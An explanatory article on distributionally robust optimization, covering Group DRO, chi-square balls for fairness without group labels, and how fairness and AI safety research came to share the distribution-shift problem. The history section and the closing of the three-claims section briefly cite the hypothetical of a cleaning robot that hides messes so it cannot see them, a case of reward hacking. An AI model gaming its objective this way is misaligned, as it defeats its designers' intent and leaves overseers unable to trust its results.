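# Distributionally Robust Optimization as a Link Between Group Fairness and Distribution Shift

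## Groups, distribution shift and worst-case training

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way to train a model, or make any other decision, when the probability distribution of future data is not known exactly. Standard training minimizes the average loss on the training data, whereas DRO minimizes the highest expected loss over a chosen set of distributions. The result therefore depends heavily on which distributions the set includes.

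Machine-learning researchers have applied distributionally robust optimization to two seemingly unrelated problems. The first is fairness, when a model does well on average but badly on a minority of the people it serves. The second is robustness, when a model does well on the data its developers collected but badly once conditions change. This is also a safety problem where people rely on the model. If the uncertainty set consists of all mixtures of known groups, both problems lead to the same objective.

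### Loss, risk and groups

A loss function $\ell$ measures how bad each prediction is. The simplest gives 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. Statisticians describe a population as a probability distribution $P$ over pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$, such as a photograph and the hair color of the person in it. The risk of a model with parameters $\theta$ is its expected loss under that distribution, $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$. With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the error rate.

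Developers have only a sample of the population, so they minimize the average loss over their training examples. This is empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard way to train a model. In practice they use a smooth loss so that the training algorithm can follow its gradient, but the argument below holds for any loss.

A good average can hide a model's failures. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of a classifier that always predicts no traffic death in the coming year, which makes it highly accurate but useless. More often, errors are concentrated in one part of the data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic changes between training and use, reports a model that identifies land use from satellite images with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8%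 in Africa.

A group is a part of the data defined by an attribute, a label or both, so each region is a group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group, which is 32.8% if those two regions are the only groups. ERM gives small groups little weight because it minimizes the average loss. A group with 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight, so a model can perform very badly on it with little effect on the average.

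Small groups fare worst when the training data contain a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in most examples but fails in some groups or settings. To study this, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A model that relies on the background will label most images correctly but fail on those 56. The paper also used CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, where the task is to tell blond hair from dark. The smallest group there is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of label and attribute.

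### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data developers trained a model on and the data it meets in use. Four kinds recur.

- In a subpopulation shift the same groups appear in different proportions. The definition in *ProME* (2026), a recent paper on group robustness, adds the condition that does the mathematical work: the distribution inside each group stays fixed.
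- In a covariate shift the inputs change while the relation of label to input stays the same. A clinic may start to see older patients although a given set of symptoms still means what it did.
- In a label shift the labels change in frequency while the inputs that go with each label look as before, as when a disease becomes more common.
- The last kind is a new domain, such as a hospital that supplied no training data. Domain generalization is the attempt to do well there after training on several other sources.

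These categories overlap, and the choice of groups determines which of them a subpopulation shift covers. A change in group proportions is a label shift if the groups are the labels, and a covariate shift if an attribute of the input defines them. When groups combine label and attribute, as in Waterbirds, a change in proportions alters the relation between label and input. For example, once waterbirds on land become common, a land background no longer predicts a landbird. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses "subpopulation shift" more broadly, to include attributes with no training data. In the narrower sense used here, that case belongs with new domains.

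Real problems often combine different kinds of distribution shift. Koh and colleagues test their satellite model on images from years after the training period. They also score it by region, and the regions are the same as in training but appear in different proportions.

### The DRO objective

Write $\mathcal{Q}$ for the uncertainty set, the set of distributions to guard against. (Operations researchers usually call it the ambiguity set.) DRO solves

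$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right].$$

For each candidate model, the inner maximum is the model's expected loss on the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ where it does worst. The outer minimum is over models, so the solution is the model with the smallest worst-case loss. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, the objective reduces to ERM.

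*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of the field, traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf's uncertainty set contained every distribution with that mean and variance. Such sets are large and include implausible members, since very different distributions can share the same mean and variance. From about 2013, researchers turned to balls, which contain all distributions within some radius of a reference distribution, usually that of the training data. The choice of distance measure determines which shifts a ball protects against.

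**Divergence balls** measure distance by how much $Q$ changes the probability of each example relative to $P$:

$$D_\phi(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\left[\phi\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right].$$

The best-known choices of $\phi$, both of which appear in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), are $\phi(t)=t\log t$, which gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $\phi(t)=(t-1)^2$, which gives the chi-square divergence used in a 2018 method for fairness without group labels. On a finite training set, the worst-case distribution in either kind of ball gives some examples more weight than their share and the rest less, but it cannot add new ones. Gao and Kleywegt, in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), point out that a Kullback-Leibler ball excludes any outcome to which the reference distribution gives zero probability.

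**Wasserstein balls** avoid that limit. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan for moving probability from one distribution to the other, where the cost depends on how far each bit of probability has to travel. Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, write it as

$$W_p(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\left(\int d(z,z')^p\,d\pi(z,z')\right)^{1/p},$$

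where $\pi$ runs over all such plans and $d$ is the distance between two examples. A slightly altered photograph lies close to the original, so a small Wasserstein ball can contain photographs that nobody ever took. Someone has to decide what "close" means for photographs, though, and much rides on that choice.

**Mixtures of groups** need no radius. Suppose the training distribution is a blend of $m$ known groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$. The set contains every blend of them:

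$$\mathcal{Q}=\left\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_gP_g \;:\; q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g=1\right\}.$$

DRO with this set is Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues preferred it because a general ball can lead to overly pessimistic models, tuned to implausible distributions. For example, if a group's share of the data is raised from a tenth to half, its examples count five times as much and all others five ninths as much, which gives a chi-square divergence of about 1.8. A ball wide enough to include that shift also includes every distribution that puts half its weight on any other tenth of the data, even the tenth with the most wrong labels. The set of mixtures includes the shift toward the group but excludes those other distributions.

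### The worst mixture is a single group

Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the expected loss of the model on group $g$. The expected loss on a mixture is the weighted average of the group losses:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\sum_{g=1}^m q_g\,L_g(\theta).$$

A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. It equals the largest term when all the weight sits on the group that has it. So, for any model,

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g\,L_g(\theta)=\max_{g}\ L_g(\theta).$$

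Sagawa and colleagues describe the same step geometrically. The possible weights form a simplex (a line segment for two groups, a triangle for three). The loss is linear in the weights, and a linear function on a simplex reaches its maximum at a corner, where one group has all the weight.

Since the two sides are equal for every $\theta$, a model that minimizes one also minimizes the other. Minimizing the worst-off group's loss is therefore the same task as guarding against every possible change in group proportions. The proof requires only that the loss be linear in the mixture weights, which is true of any expected loss. The loss can depend on the parameters in any way, so the identity holds for deep neural networks as well as linear models. It does not guarantee that a training algorithm can find the minimum.

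In a hypothetical example, group A supplies 90% of the data and group B supplies 10%. Model 1 is wrong on 4% of A and 40% of B, while Model 2 is wrong on 9% of A and 12% of B.

| B's share of users | Model 1 error | Model 2 error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
| 10% (as in training) | 7.6% | 9.3% |
| 30% | 14.8% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 10.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 12.0% |

ERM picks model 1, which has the lower error rate on the training mix. The models tie when B makes up about 15% of users, and above that share model 2 is better by a growing margin. Group DRO compares the models only on their worst group, where model 1 has a 40% error rate and model 2 has 12%, so it picks model 2. Model 2's overall error rate will never exceed 12%, whatever the mix of A and B. If the mix never changes, its error rate is 1.7 percentage points higher than model 1's.

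That trade-off may not be worthwhile. Someone who knew that B's share would stay between 5% and 14% could restrict the uncertainty set to that range. The worst case would then be 9.0% for model 1 and 9.4% for model 2, so model 1 would be the better choice even by the worst-case criterion. The full set of mixtures suits people who have no idea how the proportions will change, or who care about group B for its own sake.

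### Max-min fairness and parity

Fairness is a reason to care about group B for its own sake. In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) define a fair model as one with the highest possible worst-group accuracy and credit the idea to the philosopher John Rawls. Under this definition, called max-min fairness, the fairer of two models is the one whose worst-off group does better. Yang and colleagues note that when the groups are demographic, the worst-group objective is identical to this fairness objective.

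Much of the fairness literature instead uses parity criteria, which require some rate to be equal across groups, such as the acceptance rate, the rate of each type of error, or the share of positive predictions that are correct. The worst-group objective does not require equality, and model 2 still errs more on B than on A. A third model that errs on 13% of each group would satisfy equal error rates exactly, but both groups would be worse off than under model 2, so it is the worse model by the max-min criterion.

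*Classification* gives the general form of this objection. When the outcome is more common in one group than in another, even the best possible predictor will usually have unequal error rates, and forcing them to match makes the predictor worse for some group than it needs to be. It also replies that unequal error rates raise the question of who is harmed by mistakes, and that measuring them gives developers a reason to collect better data. That seems a good argument for reporting the gap, but a weaker one for closing it by making predictions worse.

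### Reweighting

Reweighting means giving some training examples more weight, or sampling them more often, than their share of the data. In the example, ERM would also have chosen model 2 under any weighting that brought B above roughly 15% of the total.

Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, show that for a finite set of groups with smooth losses, at every local solution of the DRO problem, the average loss over some fixed mixture of the groups has zero slope. If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped in the parameters), the DRO solution therefore minimizes the average loss on a suitably reweighted dataset. The guarantee is weaker for neural networks because a point of zero slope need not be a minimum, though Słowik and Bottou expect little practical difference. On this view, DRO mainly contributes a way to find the weights, which nobody knows beforehand.

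Their example is a linear classifier for a majority and a minority that need different decision boundaries. ERM classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while DRO classifies 83% and 82% correctly. Mathematics can't settle whether a 24-point gain for the minority justifies a 14-point loss for the majority. Słowik and Bottou also warn about groups that are hard for any model to classify, such as images from a bad camera. The maximum group loss then depends only on that group, and accuracy on the other groups falls sharply in return for tiny gains on it. They suggest subtracting from each group's loss the lowest loss achievable on that group alone, so that DRO compares how far each group falls short of its own best result. Someone still has to decide how large a shortfall is acceptable.

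### Missing groups and changes inside a group

The guarantee covers only mixtures of the groups in the training data. The maximum includes no term for a hospital that supplied no data. The bound would still hold if that hospital's data resembled a mixture of the known hospitals' data, but a new scanner or a different way of preparing tissue slides can put its data outside every such mixture.

The other gap is that the proof treats each $P_g$ as fixed, so it doesn't cover change within a group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested this kind of change. On the ordinary CelebA test, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 47.7% and Group DRO 89.3%. They then changed only the group of blond men, so that none in the training data wore glasses and all in the test data did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy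 was then 59.8%, while its average accuracy stayed above 92%. The size of the drop depends a good deal on the change. After correcting some wrong labels in the original Waterbirds data, they ran a similar test with waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test, and Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 91.7%.

Their remedy puts a Wasserstein ball around each group, wider for smaller groups, and then takes all mixtures of the distributions in those balls. It raised the result on men with glasses to 72.1%. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) arrived at much the same nested set in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*. The worst case over this set is still a single group, but with its distribution replaced by the least favorable one in its ball. The modeler again has to choose a radius and a notion of distance.

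## 2016 to 2020: how fairness and AI safety came to share a research problem

AI safety researchers took up distribution shift about two years before DRO reached the fairness literature. The much-cited agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that results from an AI system's poor design, and sorts them by where the design went wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, so that a cleaning robot knocks over a vase that the objective left out (a negative side effect) or covers up messes so that it can't see them (reward hacking). The right objective may be too difficult to check often. Or the objective may be fine but the problem arises during learning, and the paper puts distribution shift in this category.

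### What "Concrete Problems" asked for

Amodei and colleagues consider a model trained on one distribution, $p_0$, and used on another, $p^*$, with few or no labels from $p^*$. They want the model to perform well on $p^*$ most of the time, and to detect when it performs badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. DRO addresses only the first goal. A model with low worst-group error can still be fully confident in its mistakes, as speech recognizers trained on clean recordings often were when given noisy ones.

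Two of the remedies Amodei and colleagues review resemble parts of DRO. One is to weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that under covariate shift the old data can stand in for the new. This requires an estimate of $p^*$, and the weights can become very large. If a kind of input makes up 0.1% of the training data and 10% of the data in use, each such example gets a weight of 100, and the result depends on a handful of them. The covariate shift assumption also can't be tested without labels from the new distribution. Amodei and colleagues think this is especially worrying for safety because the model could fail silently. DRO does not require a single estimate of $p^*$, but it makes a similar assumption, that $p^*$ is in the uncertainty set.

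The other remedy is to train on several distributions in the hope that a model that does well on all of them will also do well on a new one. One of its authors had found that this worked for speech recognition. The paper does not suggest giving the most weight to the distribution the model handles worst. It discusses worst-case optimization in the section on safe exploration instead, as a way to prevent rare catastrophes when a robot learns by trial and error.

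"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats fairness as a separate subject. Its introduction lists fairness with privacy and security as work that the authors support but do not discuss. Near the end, they include it in a list of related topics, many of which they say overlap with accidents, and predict a "fruitful intersection" with their own work. They don't say which technical problem the two fields would share. They also say that the empirical study of practical safety problems is "likely to be robustly useful" against both short-term and long-term risks, but this claim is about the whole agenda, and distribution shift is one of its five problems.

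### Accented speech

In August 2016 Amodei, who had recently moved to OpenAI, discussed the paper with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. Amodei's example of a brittle system was a speech recognizer that does very well on unaccented American speakers in quiet surroundings but terribly on accented or noisy speech. He also gave distribution shift as one explanation for why Google's photo software had labeled people of color as gorillas. By his account, the people in its training photographs were largely or wholly white. He said the software should have recognized that the input was unfamiliar and been very careful about how it classified it.

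Both failures affect particular groups of people, and a fairness researcher could have used either as an example. Amodei still spoke of fairness as a separate social impact that interested him and some of his colleagues. The taxonomy in *Concrete Problems* classifies the photo case by a fault in the training data and has no obvious category for the insult to the people pictured. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases to find aspects that existing frameworks handle poorly.

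*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) brought DRO to fairness. It opens with the same example, a speech recognizer with high overall accuracy but high error rates on minority accents. The example's source is the paper on Deep Speech 2, a recognizer for English and Mandarin. Amodei is the first author of that paper, and *Concrete Problems* cites it too, but as an example of successful training on many distributions.

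However, the two versions of the example differ in whether the training data include the affected speakers, and this matters for DRO. In Amodei's version, the data contain no accented speakers, so worst-case training over known groups has no accented group to protect. The developers must either collect new recordings or find a way to detect unfamiliar speech. In Hashimoto and colleagues' version, minority speakers are in the data but contribute too little to the average loss, so giving them more weight can help.

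Hashimoto and colleagues comment on robustness for its own sake only once, when they say that the distributional robustness their method induces can be viewed as a benefit in itself. Sagawa and colleagues, whose 2019 paper applied Group DRO to large neural networks, connect fairness and robustness more closely. They start with models that are accurate on average but fail on rare examples, and object that these failures can be inequitable and can come from spurious correlations. In reviewing earlier work, they treat domain adaptation (methods for a known new distribution) and fairness research as approaches to the same problem, non-uniform accuracy. Neither paper discusses advanced AI in its main text.

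### The dispute over near-term and long-term AI

While this technical work was under way, AI researchers were arguing about whether to worry about present harms or about much more capable future systems. Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that talk of an existential threat distracted from the sexism and racism already built into machine-learning systems. Several people tried to reconcile the two sides, but most of their papers did not make the case for DRO.

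Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, asked whether the two kinds of work compete for media attention, funding or talent, and found little conflict over funding or talent. Krakovna named interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its outputs) and adversarial examples (inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a model err) as technical problems highly relevant to both present and future systems. Work on adversarial examples is robustness research and often considers a worst case, but over small changes to each input rather than over groups of people or changes in their proportions. Krakovna mentioned algorithmic bias only as an immediate issue that tends to attract different researchers from those who worry about superintelligence, and did not discuss distribution shift or DRO.

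Baum (2018) made a stronger version of the argument in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposing that the factions stop arguing over dates and unite around AI's effects on society. One of Baum's three proposals for doing so was "timeless" technical research, useful for both near-term and long-term AI, and the only example was *Concrete Problems*. Baum cited the 2016 interview as evidence, reporting that Amodei saw the technical problems as relevant to both, so the distinction was unnecessary.

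Amodei himself was more guarded. In Conn's transcript, he agrees that long-term risks resemble the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", particularly side effects and reward hacking, and extends the point to all five. But he only hopes that solving today's versions will "start to shed light" on the later ones, and says that many of the extreme scenarios may "become very relevant someday." He argues for starting with current systems because researchers can test their ideas on them. Baum presents this as an endorsement of the whole agenda as useful on any time scale. Even so, Baum never singles out robustness in his paper, and he treats discrimination as a near-term issue. He also observes that from a strictly long-term perspective, present cases of racial bias may matter little because their effects may not last.

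In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the perceived separation between the two a mistake. Their abstract gives privacy and algorithmic bias as examples of short-term concerns. They argue there that long-term researchers should take an interest in such concerns because research directions, policies and collaborations set now could affect what happens later. This argument is about institutions and habits as much as methods, and the abstract does not mention robustness or DRO.

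Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the distinction between near-term and long-term AI issues. They split it into four dimensions: how advanced the AI is, and how distant, how certain and how extreme its effects are. This allows for present systems having lasting effects. They ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality. If so, people who care about the distant future have a reason to care about fairness even if the two fields share no technique, and Prunkl and Whittlestone don't name one.

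These four papers give reasons for cooperation, and two of them point to some technical common ground. The idea that fairness and robustness to distribution shift are one mathematical problem came from the DRO papers and appears in none of these four. The researchers who wrote the DRO papers did not take part in the dispute.

### The grant to Percy Liang

Funding also links the DRO papers to concerns about advanced AI. In May 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker with a program on catastrophic risks, recommended $1,337,600 over four years, from July 2017 to July 2021, to support Percy Liang, a Stanford professor, and about three graduate students. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) lists the grant under "potential risks from advanced AI." Liang co-wrote both founding DRO papers, the 2018 one on fairness without group labels and the 2019 one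 on neural networks. Both appeared during the grant period and acknowledge an Open Philanthropy Project award.

It is reasonable to infer that this grant paid for at least part of both papers, but neither paper identifies the award. Sagawa and colleagues also had money from the Toyota Research Institute and fellowships from Stanford and Facebook. The grant page doesn't mention fairness, distribution shift or DRO. It says Liang would start with some of these four topics: robustness to adversarial attacks, verifying that a machine-learning system is correctly implemented, models that reliably estimate their own uncertainty, and using natural language to specify goals. The third topic is close to the second thing *Concrete Problems* called for, a model that can detect when it is performing badly.

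Still, the research had plenty of room to change direction. Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems were most promising and chose to keep the agenda relatively open. It also had aims besides technical results, such as training younger researchers and establishing AI safety as a field, so the grant could succeed even if DRO turned out to be irrelevant to advanced AI.

According to the page, Liang thought that general principles from such work were "reasonably likely" to help with global catastrophic risks from advanced AI, though this would be much harder to evaluate than the empirical progress itself. Krakovna wrote a few months later that funders such as Open Philanthropy would be unlikely to support safety work that did not generalize to advanced systems. This makes it more plausible that the funder expected some long-term benefit from Liang's research as a whole, but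 it is weak evidence about DRO in particular, which may not have been part of anyone's plan when the grant began.

### Three claims

The case for DRO as common ground between fairness and AI safety combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Fairness to groups and robustness to distribution shift are formally the same problem.
2. One training method improves both in practice.
3. Progress on that method helps with the failures that people fear from advanced AI.

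The best-supported claim about group fairness and distribution shift is that they are formally the same problem, but this has been proved only for max-min fairness and changes in the proportions of known groups, not for parity criteria or new domains. The link still attracts researchers. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a survey, matches causes of shift to safety issues through the mathematical relations between their definitions. But its four main safety issues are security, fairness, trustworthiness and "democracy," meaning broad access to AI. If fairness counts as a safety issue by definition, a fairer model is automatically a safer one, but that is not evidence that it reduces catastrophic risk.

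Experiments are needed to show whether one method improves both group fairness and reliability under distribution shift in practice. A model may do well on every group in the training examples and still fail on new examples. The groups that developers label may also not be the ones that suffer when conditions change. Hashimoto and colleagues came closest to claiming both benefits in 2018, with their remark about robustness, and Sagawa and colleagues gave both motivations for one method. Neither team set out to test whether the same trained model becomes fairer to demographic groups and more reliable in places that supplied no data.

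The claim about advanced AI has the least support. Amodei hoped for long-term relevance, Liang thought it reasonably likely, and Baum treated it as a settled feature of the *Concrete Problems* agenda, but all three were discussing research programs broader than DRO. None of them said that DRO would prevent a catastrophe, and in 2020 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch disputed that robustness research would do much for existential safety. In the taxonomy of *Concrete Problems*, side effects and reward hacking, the two problems Amodei tied most closely to long-term fears, also come from a wrong objective. DRO changes which distributions a model must do well on but leaves the loss function as the designer wrote it. If that loss rewards a robot for hiding messes, training for the worst case will make it hide them reliably in every building.

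## 2018: fairness without group labels

Group DRO requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to, and often they don't. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) gives the example of lenders in the United States, who may not ask applicants about race except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules. Hashimoto and colleagues had taken up this problem in 2018. They wanted to limit the loss of the worst-off group without knowing who was in it, how large it was or how many groups there were. They also wanted the limit to hold over time, because people whom a product serves badly tend to stop using it, and then their data is missing when the company trains the next version.

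### How a fair start can turn unfair

Their model of this process runs in rounds. A company trains on the data of its current users, each user suffers some loss and decides whether to stay, new users arrive, and the company retrains on whoever is there. Let $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ be the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, $R_k$ the group's expected loss, $\nu$ the fraction of users who stay at a given loss, and $b_k$ the number of newcomers. Then

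$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big)+b_k .$$

ERM weights groups by their size, so a group that shrinks a little gets a slightly worse model, loses more users and has even less influence in the next round. Hashimoto and colleagues call this disparity amplification and show that it can begin even when the groups have the same size and loss.

In their simplest case the model is a single number $\theta$. One group of users wants the answer $-1$, the other wants $+1$, and the loss is the squared distance from the answer they want. With equal groups ERM picks 0, and both groups have a loss of 1. Whether this balance survives a random fluctuation depends on a stability condition. For $k$ equal groups that all have loss $R$, the balance is unstable if

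$$\rho_{\max}\!\left(\nabla L\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L^{\top}\right)\;>\;\frac{k\,(1-\nu(R))}{-\nu'(R)} .$$

Here $\nabla L$ lists the slopes of the group losses at the current model, $H$ is the curvature of the average loss, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The left side measures how strongly a small change in the mix of users alters the groups' losses. The right side is the limit, set by the flow of users, above which this effect makes the balance unstable. In the example the slopes are 2 and $-2$ and the curvature is 2, so the left side is $(2^2+2^2)/2=4$. If users stay with probability $\nu(R)=e^{-R}$, the right side is $2(e-1)$, or about 3.4, so the balance is unstable.

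The drift is slow at first. If one group reaches 51% of users, ERM moves $\theta$ by 0.02 toward that group. Its loss falls to 0.96, the other group's rises to 1.04, and the difference in retention raises the larger group's share to 51.1%. Near the balance point, the larger group's excess over 50% grows by about 10% a round, so it doubles about every seven rounds, and eventually the model serves only one group.

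Whether amplification occurs depends on how users behave. If they leave more readily, with $\nu(R)=e^{-1.5R}$, the limit rises to about 4.6 and the balance becomes stable, because newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers, replace more of the population each round. For some losses, however, no retention function makes the balance stable. If the loss is the absolute distance instead of its square, ERM returns the median, and even the slightest majority moves the median all the way to the majority's position.

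### A ball that contains every large enough group

Without labels, developers can't build the set of all mixtures of groups. Hashimoto and colleagues use a chi-square ball around the overall distribution $P$ instead, with the divergence $D(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P[(dQ/dP-1)^2]$. The developers must supply one number, $a$, a lower bound on the smallest group's share of the data. A ball of radius

$$r=\left(\frac{1}{a}-1\right)^2$$

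then contains the distribution of every group at least that large. The worst-case loss over the ball is therefore at least as high as the loss of any such group, and training that lowers it puts a ceiling on all of them at once.

To prove this, suppose a group makes up a share $a$ of the data. Any given example is then at most $1/a$ times as likely in the group as in the data overall, so the ratio $t$ of the two probabilities lies between 0 and $1/a$. If $a$ is at most a half, $(t-1)^2$ is at most $(1/a-1)^2$, and so is its average.

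This radius is larger than necessary. Since $t\le 1/a$, $t^2\le t/a$. The average of $t$ is 1, so the average of $t^2$ is at most $1/a$. The divergence is that average minus 1, so it is at most $1/a-1$. A group that overlaps with no other has exactly that divergence. For $a=0.2$, every group with at least a fifth of the data is within a divergence of 4, whereas the published radius is 16.

The slack matters because a ball of radius 16 also contains distributions concentrated entirely on one seventeenth of the data, so developers who want to protect groups of 20% or more end up guarding against every slice of about 6%. For the 0-or-1 loss, a model with overall error rate $p$ has a worst-case error rate over the ball of $p+\sqrt{r\,p(1-p)}$, up to a maximum of 100%. The table is for a model that is wrong on 5% of examples.

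| Worst case considered | Error rate |
|---|---|
| All errors fall in one group with 20% of the data | 25% |
| Chi-square ball of radius 4 | 49% |
| Chi-square ball of radius 16 | 92% |

With the published radius, the bound reaches 100% at an overall error rate of only 6%, so beyond that point it can't be used to tell a good model from a bad one. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) show that conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share $a$ of the examples, gives a tighter bound than the chi-square ball. In the table's example, the CVaR bound is 25%, the same as the true worst case.

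### Training on the excess loss

Searching a ball of distributions directly would be slow, but the worst case has an equivalent form, its dual, that involves only the training distribution:

$$\max_{D(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\min_{\eta}\left\{\sqrt{1+r}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}+\eta\right\}.$$

The term $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which an example's loss exceeds the threshold $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't. The objective squares this excess, so examples with losses below the threshold contribute nothing. With a threshold of 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.4 contributes 0, one with a loss of 1 contributes 0.25, and one with a loss of 1.5 contributes 1.

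For $a=0.2$ and a radius of 16, the constant in front is $\sqrt{17}$, about 4.1. A radius of 4 would give $\sqrt5$, about 2.2. Hashimoto and colleagues give $\sqrt{1+2\cdot 16}$, about 5.7, which appears to come from a definition of the divergence with an extra factor of one half. Zhai and colleagues use that definition but halve the radius to match, so they get $\sqrt{17}$. A constant that is too large leaves the bound valid but raises the best threshold, so training concentrates on fewer, higher-loss examples.

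To train the model, developers fix the threshold $\eta$ and minimize the average squared excess with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The constant does not affect this step. They then repeat it for other thresholds and keep the one that gives the lowest value of the full expression. If the loss is convex, they can find the best threshold by binary search. Otherwise, they tune $\eta$ like any other hyperparameter.

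To extend the guarantee over time, Hashimoto and colleagues show that a group that starts above the share $a$ stays above it if its loss is low enough in every round. How low the loss must be depends on the new users. For example, if a group supplies twice the share $a$ of new users and no group ever keeps more than 90% of its users, the group stays above $a$ as long as it keeps at least 80% of its own. A company without group labels can't observe any of these quantities, and Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

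### The simulation and the autocomplete study

The simulation uses two clusters of points and a linear classifier. One boundary classifies both clusters well, but the best boundary for either cluster alone classifies only half of the other correctly. Both groups begin with 1,000 users and gain 1,000 each round, and users leave in proportion to the error rate. Under ERM, one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. DRO with $a=0.2$ kept that group's accuracy at about 80%. Even when the minority made up 1% of the data, far below the assumed 20%, DRO classified 75% of it correctly.

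Hashimoto and colleagues then tested the method with people. They trained simple next-word predictors on tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, which an earlier project had separated by estimating the writers' demographics. They used five training sets, with the share of African-American English ranging from 10% to 90%, and trained one model with ERM and one with DRO on each. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each retyped ten tweets using suggestions from one of the ten models. The study collected 1,000 responses, 50 for each combination of model and dialect. It measured retention by whether workers said they would use the suggestions in their own writing, and it also asked them to rate their happiness with the task from 1 to 5.

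The team used these answers to estimate retention and satisfaction at every possible mix of dialects, and then simulated many rounds. For the minority dialect, DRO raised retention from 0.7 to 0.85 and median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0, with a slight decline for the majority dialect.

This is decent evidence that DRO made the suggestions more useful for African-American English. It is much weaker evidence about amplification, since no one left a service and no one retrained a model on those who remained. The researchers also assigned each worker a dialect to copy, so the answers may differ from those of people who normally write that way. Judging by their written comments, workers seemed to value the completion of slang more than that of common words, a preference the training loss doesn't reflect.

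### High losses that do not belong to a group

The method treats any sufficiently large set of high-loss examples as a possible minority. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had found a serious problem with this approach in classification. With the 0-or-1 loss, the worst-case error over a divergence ball increases with the ordinary error rate until it reaches 100%, so below that point DRO and ERM select the same model.

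The two models compared earlier illustrate this. Group DRO chose model 2, which makes more errors overall but far fewer on the minority. With $a=0.1$, the minority's share, and the smaller radius of 9, the chi-square bound is 87% for model 1 and 96% for model 2. DRO without labels therefore chooses model 1, despite its far higher error rate on the minority. The bound depends only on how many errors a model makes in total (7.6% for model 1 and 9.3% for model 2), not on which group they affect.

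In practice developers train with smooth losses, so DRO may still help. Hu and colleagues show that DRO then behaves like ERM with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, its predictions still match those of the best classifier for the training distribution. A restricted model can learn a different boundary, as the linear classifier in the simulation did. Hashimoto and colleagues accept the objection but reply that the bound remains valid and is nearly tight when losses vary much more between groups than within them. That condition fits their simulated cases, but without group labels no one can check whether it fits a real dataset.

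As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose having users sort the data into categories and letting only the proportions of the categories change. In an income-prediction task with two income classes as the categories, ERM and ordinary DRO both had a worst-case error rate of 30.4% over such changes, compared with 19.1% for the structured version. On the unchanged mix, the structured version raised the error rate from 15.3% to 18.7%. The structured version is close to Group DRO and again requires labels.

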